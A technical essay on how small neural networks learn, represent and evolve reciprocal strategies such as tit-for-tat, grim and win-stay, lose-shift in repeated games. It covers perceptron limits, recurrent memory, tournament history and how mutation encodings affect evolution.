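# How small neural networks learn and represent reciprocity in repeated games

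## Repeated games, reciprocal strategies and small networks

In a repeated game, the same two players meet over many rounds, and each sees what the other did before choosing again. Reciprocity means making one's cooperation depend on the partner's past cooperation. Biologists and economists use repeated games to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each gain by withholding it, and computer scientists use them to test programs that evolve or learn. Some of these programs are artificial neural networks, ranging from a single unit to networks with a few thousand adjustable numbers. At that size, one can often write down a network's whole strategy and trace it to particular numbers. The question behind this work is what one must check before saying that a network has learned to reciprocate.

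### Three games

In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A pair such as CD gives the player's own move first and the partner's second. The payoffs for the four outcomes are conventionally labelled R (the reward for mutual cooperation), S (the "sucker's" payoff to a lone cooperator), T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator) and P (the punishment for mutual defection).

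| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC (R) | 3 | b − c | b − c/2 |
| CD (S) | 0 | −c | b − c |
| DC (T) | 5 | b | b |
| DD (P) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 for defecting (T) and 3 for cooperating (R). A player facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating (S). Defecting gives a higher payoff either way, yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The definition usually also requires R to exceed the average of T and S. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994) explain in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that without this condition, two players could do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from mutual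 cooperation.

The donation game is a simpler prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. The cost of cooperating is the same whatever the partner does, whereas in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game it is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Long-run payoffs in the donation game therefore depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on when. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses this property.

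The snowdrift game differs from both. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and takes effort c, which they split if both shovel. The best response to a defector is to cooperate, since b − c is better than staying stuck. Taking turns gives the same average payoff as sharing the work, so a pair that alternates may be doing well. Cooperation after a partner's defection therefore means something different in this game, and applying a result from one game to another requires justification.

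### Why repetition makes conditional cooperation worthwhile

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. After every round there is a probability δ of another, so two tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 in each round, expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). This is less than the total from cooperating when δ is above 1/2. A player can also alternate, defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to retaliate. Alternating earns more than cooperating until δ reaches 2/3. Because tit-for-tat's move depends only on the partner's last move, no other departure does better than the better of these two. In the donation game, both conditions reduce to δ ≥ c/b.

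Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma requires that the players not know which round is the last. If both know, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. García and van Veelen (2018) explain this argument in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and stress that an uncertain end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Always defecting remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who defects no matter what.

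### Strategies as tables

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round, and a first move, which is C for every strategy below except always-defect.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
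| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the generous version, x is the chance of forgiving a defection and lies between 0 and 1. Grim cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. One round of memory is enough for this because Grim's own last defection records that the partner has defected. Once Grim has played D, both entries that can apply are 0, so it defects again. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0.

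Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift respond differently to mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the partner retaliates in the next round while the first player returns to cooperation. The two then swap roles every round, indefinitely or until another mistake. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to mutual cooperation two rounds after the same mistake. The player who defected got 5 and stays with D, while the other got 0 and shifts to D. Both then get 1 and shift back to C. Against a player who always defects, however, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and is exploited each time.

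Some of these strategies, called reactive strategies, depend only on the partner's last move. A reactive strategy is defined by two probabilities of cooperating, p after the partner's C and q after the partner's D, so its table is (p, q, p, q). Its degree of reciprocity is r = p − q, which is 1 for tit-for-tat, 1 − x for the generous version, and 0 for both always-cooperate and always-defect.

In the donation game, each time the partner cooperates, it gives up c now and raises the reactive player's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, which adds δrb to the partner's expected payoff. Cooperating with a reactive player is therefore worthwhile when δrb is greater than c, whatever else has happened in the game. A single value of r cannot describe win-stay, lose-shift in this way, because its response to the partner also depends on its own last move. After cooperating, it copies the partner's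 last move, so r is +1. After defecting, it does the opposite, so r is −1. The average of the two is zero, the same as for a strategy that ignores the partner's moves.

Many strategies fall outside the table. LaPorte and colleagues mention tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row and so needs a longer memory.

### From a table to a network

A unit, the smallest piece of a neural network, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a function to the sum, z. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability of cooperating.

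A single unit is a reactive strategy if its one input is +1 when the partner has just cooperated and −1 when the partner has just defected. With a weight of 4 and a bias of 0, the unit cooperates with probability 0.98 after C and 0.02 after D, which is close to tit-for-tat. Raising the bias to 2 changes these probabilities to 0.998 and 0.12, giving a generous tit-for-tat with r of about 0.88. With a weight of 0 and a bias of 4, the unit cooperates 98% of the time whatever the partner did. In this case, the weight makes the unit reciprocate, and the bias sets its general inclination to cooperate.

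Larger networks have a hidden layer, a row of units whose outputs feed other units, between the inputs and the final choice. This layer lets the choice depend on combinations of inputs, which some strategies require. In a feedforward network, signals run only forward from inputs to output, so the same inputs always give the same probability.

A recurrent connection feeds a unit's last value back in as an input. Suppose a hidden unit starts at 0 and receives 1 when the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise. It has a weight of 8 on that input, a weight of 8 on its own last value and a bias of −4. While the partner cooperates, the unit's value stays near 0.02. A single defection raises it to 0.98. When the partner cooperates again, the input returns to 0, but the unit's last value now contributes nearly 8, so the sum stays close to 4 and the value stays near 0.98. An output unit with a weight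 of −8 on this hidden unit and a bias of 4 then cooperates with probability 0.98 before the first defection and 0.02 in every round after it. The network therefore plays a strategy close to grim, even though it doesn't receive its own moves as input.

### Two ways of changing the weights

An evolutionary loop can find such weights without anyone choosing them by hand. It starts with a population of networks with random weights. Each network plays repeated games against a set of opponents, and its score is its average payoff. Networks with higher scores leave more copies, and mutation makes small random changes to the copies' weights, which gives selection new variants to act on. The next generation then plays. The loop needs only one score per network and has no rule for working out which move earned it. The opponents can be fixed programs or the rest of the population, and in the second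 case the task changes as the population does.

Learning from reward changes a single player during play. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the principle plainly: a good result should strengthen the tendency to repeat the action that led to it, and a bad result should weaken it. They used Q-learning, a method that holds, for each situation s and each move a, an estimate Q(s, a) of the payoff to come. After every round the learner makes the correction

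Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [payoff + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the step and γ the weight given to the future. The learner mostly plays the move with the higher estimate and now and then tries the other. A lookup table can hold the estimates, or a network can compute them, in which case the correction goes into its weights.

Sandholm and Crites tried both lookup tables and recurrent networks. All their learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but all had trouble against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing. In those games, the players with lookup tables, longer histories and longer periods of exploration did best. Barto (1996) called the results mixed in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, the final report of the project behind these experiments, and concluded that games of this kind needed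 more sophisticated algorithms.

### From tournaments to evolved networks

The political scientist Robert Axelrod began this line of work around 1980 by inviting people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first tournament, 14 entries and a random player played one another in games of 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, had the highest average score. Axelrod circulated the results and asked for new entries. He received 62 from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again.

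Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested that second victory in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* by getting the surviving Fortran programs to run and repeating the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Players in these tournaments cooperated 75% of the time on average. When Knight and colleagues put the old entries into a field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the originals, at 16th. An evolved lookup table came first, and two evolved neural networks came fourth and fifth. So the tournaments support reciprocity as a good policy among players who mostly reciprocate already, and a strategy's rank depends heavily on who else is playing.

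Axelrod (1987) moved from submitted strategies to evolved ones in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. He wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, each C or D. Three past rounds with four outcomes each make 64 possible histories, so 64 letters gave the move after each history. The other six described imaginary rounds before the game, which gave the strategy a history to use for its first moves. There are 2^70 such strings, about 10^21. He evolved populations of 20 for 50 generations, and each strategy played 151-round games against eight programs chosen to represent the second tournament. A strategy with an average score got one mating, and one that scored a standard deviation above average got two. Offspring combined parts of two parents' strings, with an average of half a mutation per string.

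Most of the 40 runs produced rules that resembled tit-for-tat, and across all runs the evolved rules made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. In 11 runs, the typical member of the population scored at least 450, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. These rules defected on the first move and used the opponent's response to distinguish between opponents. They exploited one of the eight and settled into mutual cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that they would do as well in other environments, since they had adapted to eight fixed opponents. In ten further runs, the members of the population played each other instead. Cooperation fell at first because few players reciprocated it, then recovered after ten or twenty generations as reciprocators encountered one another.

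Other researchers soon replaced the string with finite-state machines, which list a set of states, a move for each state and a rule for changing state after each of the partner's moves. Smucker and colleagues describe how John Miller evolved such machines with occasional misread moves and saw the same dip and recovery. By the mid-1990s, researchers were also using the same evolutionary loop on lists of network weights, though they could not read a strategy directly from the weights.

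### What a claim of reciprocity has to rule out

If two copies of an evolved network cooperate for all 151 rounds, every round is CC. Their play then reveals only the first column of the strategy table, where always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay, lose-shift all have a 1, so it can't show which of these strategies the network uses. A high score against tit-for-tat doesn't establish reciprocity either. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that the best reply to tit-for-tat in a long game is to cooperate always, and a learner that has found this reply may be ignoring its partner.

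Selection acts on scores, so it leaves the same ambiguity. García and van Veelen point out that always-cooperate does exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat itself, so it can spread by chance until there are enough unconditional cooperators for always-defect to invade. Axelrod noticed a related effect in his strings, where letters for histories that rarely occurred became uniform across a population merely because its members shared ancestors. An entry that play never reaches can hold any move, and finding the same move throughout a population is not evidence that the entry is useful.

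Evidence of reciprocity therefore has to come from rounds in which the partner defects, and from rounds after the network has cooperated as well as rounds after it has defected, because win-stay, lose-shift responds to the partner's move in opposite ways in those two cases. A single defection is not enough to distinguish some strategies. Grim and tit-for-tat both respond by defecting, and differ only after the partner returns to cooperation.

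A strategy's next move can correlate perfectly with its partner's last move even if the strategy does not depend on the partner's moves. The strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), for example, always repeats its own last move. If its games consist of long runs of CC and long runs of DD, its next move will match the partner's last move every time, as tit-for-tat's would, even though its r is zero. To tell the two strategies apart, an experimenter has to change the partner's move while keeping the network's own past moves the same.

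## Choosing a network that can express the strategy

If win-stay, lose-shift never appears in a population of networks that evolves for thousands of generations, selection may have worked against the strategy, or the networks may have been unable to play it with any weights. An experimenter can check the second possibility in advance by setting weights by hand to produce strategies. Doing so also shows how much of a network's behaviour depends on the inputs the experimenter chose.

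### One threshold unit

Here C is +1, D is −1, x is the partner's last move, and y is the player's own last move. A threshold unit, also called a perceptron, cooperates if its weighted inputs and its bias add up to more than zero. Tit-for-tat needs only a weight of 1 on x, so its condition is x > 0. Grim's condition is x + y − 1 > 0. After CC the sum is 1, after CD or DC it is −1, and after DD it is −3, so the unit cooperates only after CC.

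A deterministic memory-one rule gives C or D for each of the four outcomes, so there are 16 possible rules. One threshold unit can represent 14 of them.

| Example | Cooperates after | Condition | Rules of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | every outcome | 1 > 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | CC, DC | x > 0 | 4 |
| Grim | CC | x + y − 1 > 0 | 4 |
| Defect only after mutual defection | CC, CD, DC | x + y + 1 > 0 | 4 |

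Changing the signs of the weights or the bias, or using y in place of x, gives the other rules in each row. The two missing rules are win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates when x = y, and its opposite, which cooperates when x ≠ y.

No weights work for win-stay, lose-shift. If u is the weight on x, v the weight on y and b the bias, the sum is u + v + b after CC and −u − v + b after DD, and these add up to 2b. The sums after CD and DC are −u + v + b and u − v + b, which also add up to 2b. Win-stay, lose-shift needs the first two sums to be positive, so 2b must be positive. It also needs the other two to be zero or less, so 2b must be zero or less, which is a contradiction.

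Geometrically, the four outcomes are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit draws a straight line and cooperates on one side of it. Rules that a line can produce are called linearly separable. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates at two opposite corners, and no line separates those from the other two. QuantEcon's *Networks and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from Thomas Sargent's 1993 book on bounded rationality, recounts how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 work on this limit contributed to a long period of disenchantment with perceptrons.

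A sigmoid unit has a softer version of this limit. Its weighted sum is the log odds of cooperating, so by the argument above, the odds after CC times the odds after DD must equal the odds after CD times the odds after DC. Suppose a unit cooperates with probability 0.98 after CC and 0.02 after CD and DC, as a noisy win-stay, lose-shift player would. Its odds of cooperating after DD must then be 1 to 117,649, so a single unit that gets these three entries right plays grim instead.

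Longer histories make the limit much tighter. The three rounds of history in Axelrod's strings would give a network six inputs. Of the 2^64 possible tables for those histories, only about 15 million are linearly separable, which is fewer than one in a trillion.

### Hidden units

Two hidden units are enough for win-stay, lose-shift. Let each apply the function ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise:

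h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(−x − y − 1)

The first unit, h₁, is 1 after CC and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 1 after DD and 0 otherwise. The output unit cooperates if h₁ + h₂ − ½ > 0, which happens only after CC or DD. If the output is a sigmoid of 8(h₁ + h₂) − 4, the network cooperates with probability 0.98 after those two outcomes and 0.02 after the others.

The first hidden unit alone computes grim's condition. One extra unit returns the network to cooperation after mutual defection, and deleting that unit leaves a grim player.

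The method extends to any deterministic table. With k inputs coded as +1 and −1, a ReLU unit can detect one particular history if each input's weight equals its value in that history and the bias is −(k − 1). The unit outputs 1 for that history and 0 for every other. The network needs one such unit for each history that calls for the rarer move, and it can make the other move by default. This takes at most 32 hidden units for the 64 possible three-round histories. Many tables need far fewer, but a network with two or three hidden units can express only a small part of what Axelrod's strings could.

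### Inputs

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the number of units. If the network receives the product xy as an input, it needs only one threshold unit to express win-stay, lose-shift, with the condition xy > 0. It also needs only one for tit-for-two-tats if it receives the partner's last two moves, x and x′. The condition is then x + x′ + 1 > 0, which fails only after two defections.

Some networks receive payoffs instead of moves, including those that Luke McNally and colleagues evolved in 2012. Suppose the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1, and a unit's only input is its own last payoff. The player gets 6 or 7 when the partner cooperates and 1 or 2 when the partner defects, so the unit can play tit-for-tat with a single threshold at 4. It can no longer play grim, because it would have to cooperate after 6 and defect after both 2 and 7. It also can't play win-stay, lose-shift,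 which requires cooperating after 2 and 6 and defecting after 1 and 7. Such a unit can play 8 of the 16 rules.

Adding the player's own last move as a second input lets the network express grim again, but not win-stay, lose-shift. After playing C, a win-stay, lose-shift player repeats C if the payoff was 6 and switches to D if it was 1. After playing D, it switches to C if the payoff was 2 and repeats D if it was 7. A higher payoff therefore has to make cooperation more likely after C and less likely after D, which a single weight on the payoff can't do.

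A payoff-reading unit also plays a different strategy when the payoffs change. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the unit with its threshold at 4 defects after mutual cooperation, because its payoff was only 3. If two copies play each other and both open with C, they defect in every later round. A unit that reads moves would keep playing tit-for-tat.

The numbers used to code the moves also affect how a network behaves. A sigmoid unit with a weight of 3 on the partner's move and a bias of 0 cooperates with probability 0.05 after a defection if defection is coded as −1, but with probability 0.5 if it is coded as 0. A report of a network's weights is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the inputs are coded.

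### How the bias acts as generosity

Take the smallest network that can reciprocate, a sigmoid unit σ with weight w on x and bias b. (In this section b always means the bias. The benefit in the donation game appears in words.) The unit is a reactive strategy with

p = σ(w + b) after C, and q = σ(b − w) after D.

To find how often two copies cooperate with each other in a long game, call that frequency s. Each copy cooperates with probability p after the other's C, which happens a fraction s of the time, and with probability q otherwise. So s = ps + q(1 − s). With r = p − q, this gives

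s = q/(1 − r).

With w = 3 and b = 0, the unit copies its partner correctly 95% of the time. Two such players still cooperate only half the time, because the unit is as likely to defect by mistake after C as to cooperate by mistake after D, and copying spreads both kinds of mistake equally. A larger weight makes mistakes rarer, but at b = 0 the long-run frequency of cooperation is 50% for every positive w.

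The bias, b, breaks the tie, and the table shows the effect of varying it while w stays at 3. The last column gives 1/r, the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperating with the unit is worthwhile when δ is close to 1.

| b | p | q | r | Cooperation in self-play | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.863 | 13% | 1.16 |
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 50% | 1.10 |
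| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.863 | 87% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.724 | 98% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 99.5% | 2.01 |

At b = 2, the two copies cooperate about 98% of the time. The unit cooperates after 27% of defections, so the copies soon return to mutual cooperation after a mistake, and mistaken defections after C have become rare. When w is large, the odds of cooperation in self-play are close to e^(2b) and barely depend on w.

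The last two columns show the drawback of generosity. A more forgiving unit gives its partner less reason to cooperate, and it cooperates with always-defect 27% of the time at b = 2 and half the time at b = 3. If the bias rises to 6 and the weight stays at 3, r falls to 0.05 and the unit cooperates almost unconditionally. So a large weight on the partner's move doesn't establish reciprocity by itself, and one has to compute p and q from both the weight and the bias.

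With w = 3, a ten-round game would also make networks with b = 0 and b = 2 look more alike than they are, because the chance of cooperating approaches its long-run frequency gradually. The gap shrinks to r times its previous size each round. When two copies with b = 0 open with C, each still has a 68% chance of cooperating ten rounds later, and this figure settles at 50% only after about 50 rounds. With b = 2, it stays near 98% throughout.

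### Memory in recurrent units

If a network receives only the partner's last move, tit-for-two-tats requires recurrent connections. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(−x), which is 1 when the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise. The second takes the first unit's value from the previous round, through a recurrent weight of 1. Both units start at 0. The network cooperates if 1½ minus the sum of the two units is above zero.

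| Partner's move | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Network's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | C |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | C |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | D |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | C |

Recurrence can also stand in for a missing input. In the network for win-stay, lose-shift, h₁ + h₂ is 1 when the network chose C and 0 when it chose D. The player's own last move is therefore 2(h₁ + h₂) − 1, using the previous round's values, and recurrent weights can supply it. Substituting this for y gives

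h₁ = ReLU(x + 2h₁′ + 2h₂′ − 2)
h₂ = ReLU(−x − 2h₁′ − 2h₂′)

where the primes mark the previous round. If h₁ starts at 1 and h₂ at 0, the network plays win-stay, lose-shift while receiving only the partner's moves.

The two versions differ when one of two cooperating players chooses C but the game records D. The version with y as an input receives the recorded D, and the pair recovers in the usual two rounds. The recurrent version still holds the C it chose, so it plays C again while its partner retaliates, and the pair needs three rounds to recover. An experimenter who adds noise to the moves has to decide whether the networks receive the moves they chose or the moves the game recorded.

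*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) shows how to turn any finite-state machine into a recurrent network of sigmoid units. The machines read strings of symbols and accept or reject them. For a strategy, the symbols are the partner's moves and accepting means cooperating. In the network, each state has its own unit, which is near 1 when the machine is in that state and near 0 otherwise, and one more unit gives the output.

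Each weight in this recipe applies to the product of a state unit's value and an input's value, so it has an effect only when the machine is in a given state and the partner has just made a given move. If that combination leads to a new state, it has a weight of H to the new state's unit and −H to the old one's. If the machine stays in the same state, the combination has a weight of H to that state's unit. The combination's weight to the output is H if the machine cooperates in the state it reaches and −H if it defects. Every unit has a bias of −H/2.

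With H = 8, the new state's unit gets 8 − 4 = 4 and takes the value 0.98. The old state's unit gets −8 − 4 = −12 and takes a value of practically 0, and any other state's unit gets −4 and takes the value 0.02. Win-stay, lose-shift needs two state units, an output unit and ten nonzero weights. This network can express the strategy, which a single threshold unit cannot, because it multiplies states by inputs.

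It is hard to keep the values near 0 and 1 over many rounds. The simplest case is a unit whose only input is its own previous value, with weight H and bias −H/2. When H is above 4, the unit has one stable value near 1 and another near 0. When H is 4 or less, its value drifts to 0.5 from any start. The hidden unit of the earlier grim network has H = 8, so it holds its record of a defection indefinitely. With H = 3, the record is nearly lost after ten rounds, because a unit that starts at 1 and a unit that starts at 0 are both within about 0.02 of 0.5.

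In a larger network, the small values of all the inactive units add up and push the active units away from their correct values. Omlin and Giles built a network for a random 100-state machine and ran it on 1,000 random strings, each 1,000 symbols long, raising H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. The network classified poorly at low H, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3. They also proved that every machine has a finite H that keeps its states stable on strings of any length.

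Omlin and Giles did this work because trained recurrent networks often fail on strings much longer than those they were trained on. Similarly, in a repeated game, a network whose recurrent weights are too small can behave like grim for 20 rounds but resume cooperation by round 60, and a test that stops at round 20 would miss this failure.

The products also make the network much smaller. For a 100-state machine with two input symbols, the recipe uses 101 units and at most 600 programmed weights. Omlin and Giles quote upper bounds of 698 units and 21,594 weights for an earlier construction without products by Paolo Frasconi and colleagues.

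*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) used a related construction for repeated games. A program compiles strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim, win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-two-tats into recurrent networks of 32 ReLU units. Each network has 1,218 weights and biases, and its inputs are the partner's last move and a signal that marks the first round. A compiled n-state machine uses 2n + 1 active units, so 32 units have room for 15 states.

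Sigmoid units with large weights pull their values back towards 0 and 1, but ReLU units don't. A ReLU unit with a recurrent weight of exactly 1 keeps its stored value, but over 100 rounds a weight of 1.01 multiplies that value by about 2.7 and a weight of 0.99 multiplies it by about 0.37. Crayton checked each network against its intended machine on every sequence of partner moves up to a set length, which catches any such error within that length.

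### How small a network can support cooperation

Economists studied small networks to learn how simple players could be while cooperation remained an equilibrium. The standard benchmark is the folk theorem, which holds that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each gets more than it could secure on its own. Its proofs allow strategies of any complexity.

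*Perceptrons Play the Repeated Prisoners-Dilemma* (Cho, 1995) proves a folk theorem for players who are perceptrons with a single associative unit between the inputs and the response. The theorem requires mutual cooperation to be efficient, meaning that no other outcome would improve one player's payoff without lowering the other's. Cho describes these players as barely more capable than someone using fictitious play, who counts the partner's past moves and chooses the best reply to their frequencies.

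According to QuantEcon, the proof relies on the fact that a perceptron can easily play a trigger strategy, which cooperates until a violation and then punishes. For example, a unit that receives a running count N of the partner's defections plays grim if it cooperates when ½ − N > 0. The unit can be this simple because the count already summarises the whole history.

Cho's *Bounded rationality, neural network and folk theorem in repeated games with discounting* uses networks with at most seven associative units for two-player games with discounting, where players give later payoffs less weight. Each unit performs only an elementary operation, such as a maximum, a minimum or a threshold. The same bound holds for every payoff combination that the folk theorem covers.

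Cho and Sargent (1996), in *Neural networks for encoding and adapting in dynamic economies*, argued for neural networks as models of economic behaviour. Spiliopoulos (2009), in *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games*, summarises their result that a single perceptron can support every payoff that players can get in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that a slightly larger network can do the same for any game with two players and two moves. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including those the players never reach.

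QuantEcon states the earlier form of Cho's result more strongly, as showing that a pair of perceptrons can represent all subgame-perfect strategy pairs. The difference matters for anyone studying particular strategies. Two grim players get the payoffs of mutual cooperation, and so do two win-stay, lose-shift players, but a threshold unit that reads the last round can play only grim of these two strategies. Grim can therefore stand in for win-stay, lose-shift in a theorem about payoffs. Such a theorem doesn't show that a small network can play whichever strategy an experimenter has in mind, or that evolution or training would find the right weights.

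*Perceptron versus automaton* (Béal, 2007) gives examples showing that perceptrons and finite-state machines can each play strategies the other can't. A two-state machine can play win-stay, lose-shift, but a threshold unit that reads only the last round can't. A threshold unit that receives running counts of the partner's cooperations and defections can cooperate whenever the partner has cooperated in more than half the rounds so far. No finite-state machine can play this rule in a game of unlimited length, because it would have to track the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit.

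In games with a known last round, unrestricted players would defect throughout. Béal's main result is that cooperation in almost every round of such a game can be an equilibrium if one player is a sufficiently simple perceptron and the other is a finite-state machine, even when the machine has more states than the game has rounds. Limiting what a player can express may therefore help cooperation, and a larger network won't necessarily cooperate more.

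Experiments with continuous moves appear to support the opposite conclusion. In these games a move can take any value from −1, full defection, to +1, full cooperation. Paul Harrald and David Fogel evolved networks to play such a game in 1996 and found that cooperation required a minimum number of hidden nodes.

Expressive power alone doesn't explain such a minimum, because a single unit with output tanh(2x) can already sustain cooperation with a copy of itself. Here tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. The pair's moves settle at 0.96 if both open with a positive move, and at −0.96 if both open with a negative one. Adding a bias of 0.5 lets the pair reach cooperation from any shared opening above about −0.59, so the bias again acts as generosity.

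This unit punishes partial defection only weakly. A partner who drops from 0.96 to 0.5 gives 0.46 less but receives only 0.20 less in return. A single unit with different weights, tanh(20x − 16), corrects this. It outputs 0.999 in response to full cooperation and almost complete defection in response to a move of 0.5. Sustaining cooperation and resisting partial defection therefore requires no hidden nodes. When an evolutionary experiment finds a minimum number of hidden nodes, the more likely reason is that mutation and selection had difficulty reaching such weights, or keeping them once the rest of the population changed.

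### Different weights, same strategy

Many weight settings produce tit-for-tat. A threshold unit with weights u on x and v on y, and bias b, plays it whenever u is greater than |v| + |b|, because the partner's move x then determines the sign of the sum. For example, u = 1, v = 0, b = 0 and u = 5, v = −2, b = 1 both satisfy this condition.

Hidden units add two exact symmetries. Their order is arbitrary, so exchanging two units along with all their connections changes nothing. A network with 32 hidden units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings. ReLU units can also change scale, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. In a recurrent network, the outgoing weights include those that carry the unit's value into the next round. A unit's weight on its own last value is both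 incoming and outgoing, so the two factors cancel and the weight stays the same. Crayton used both operations, and added surplus units, to disguise copies of the compiled networks without changing their function. Anyone recovering a state machine from weights has to allow for these changes.

Some networks play the same strategy without being related by either symmetry. For example, one recurrent unit can replace the two in the network for tit-for-two-tats. Its value is h = ReLU(½h′ − x), where h′ is its previous value, initially 0. A cooperation resets h to 0, one defection raises it to 1, and a second in a row raises it to 1.5. The network defects if h is above 1.25. The unit stores the length of the current run of defections as a single graded value, instead of storing the last two moves separately as the two-unit version does.

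These facts make it risky to compare or combine networks weight by weight. The two-unit network for win-stay, lose-shift plays identically to a copy with its hidden units in the opposite order. But averaging their weights cancels every weight on x and y and leaves two hidden units that are always 0, so the average network always defects. Recombining the two networks, as Axelrod's procedure did with strings, can also change the strategy. An offspring that takes its first hidden unit from one parent and its second from the other may get two copies of h₁ and none of h₂, in which case it plays grim even though both parents play win-stay, lose-shift.

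## Choosing the encoding and the mutations, and why reciprocity may fail to evolve

A population of neural networks may keep defecting for thousands of generations even though some setting of their weights may produce tit-for-tat. Evolution changes a population's existing weights a little at a time, so the result also depends on the intermediate strategies between the starting strategy and tit-for-tat. The experimenter influences these intermediate strategies by choosing the encoding and the mutation rule. The encoding determines how inheritable numbers become a strategy, for example through a lookup table, a state machine or a network's weights. The mutation rule sets which of those numbers can change in an offspring, how often and by how much.

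### Mutational distance

The mutational distance between two strategies is the smallest number of mutations that turns one into the other. In a table with one entry for the partner's C and one for the partner's D, always-defect has D in both entries. Tit-for-tat differs only in the first entry, which is C, so one flip turns always-defect into tit-for-tat. The two strategies are further apart in larger tables.

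In *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Finocchiaro and Mathias used four encodings, each with an average of one mutation per offspring. The distances below exclude the opening move.

| Encoding | What a mutation does | From always-defect to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Table of the partner's last three moves (8 entries) | Flips an entry | 4 flips |
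| Table of both players' last three moves (64 entries) | Flips an entry | 32 flips |
| Eight probabilities, one for each history of the partner's last three moves | Adds a little random noise | Four probabilities must climb from 0 to 1 |
| State machine with 16 states | Flips a move or redirects a change of state | 1 flip, if the defector never leaves its current state |

In the 64-entry table, 32 histories end with the partner's C, and tit-for-tat needs a C after every one of them. The state machine needs only one change because it uses the same instruction whatever happened earlier. One mutation per offspring therefore changes behavior far more in some encodings than in others.

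Weights vary continuously, so the natural way to measure how far apart two networks are is the straight-line distance between their weight settings, compared with the size of a typical mutation. For example, the single sigmoid unit described earlier has a weight w on the partner's last move and a bias b. At (w, b) = (0, −3), it cooperates 4.7% of the time whatever the partner did. At (3, 0), it copies the partner 95% of the time. The distance between these settings is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. If a mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each number, covering that distance takes about 21 steps of one standard deviation, all in the right direction.

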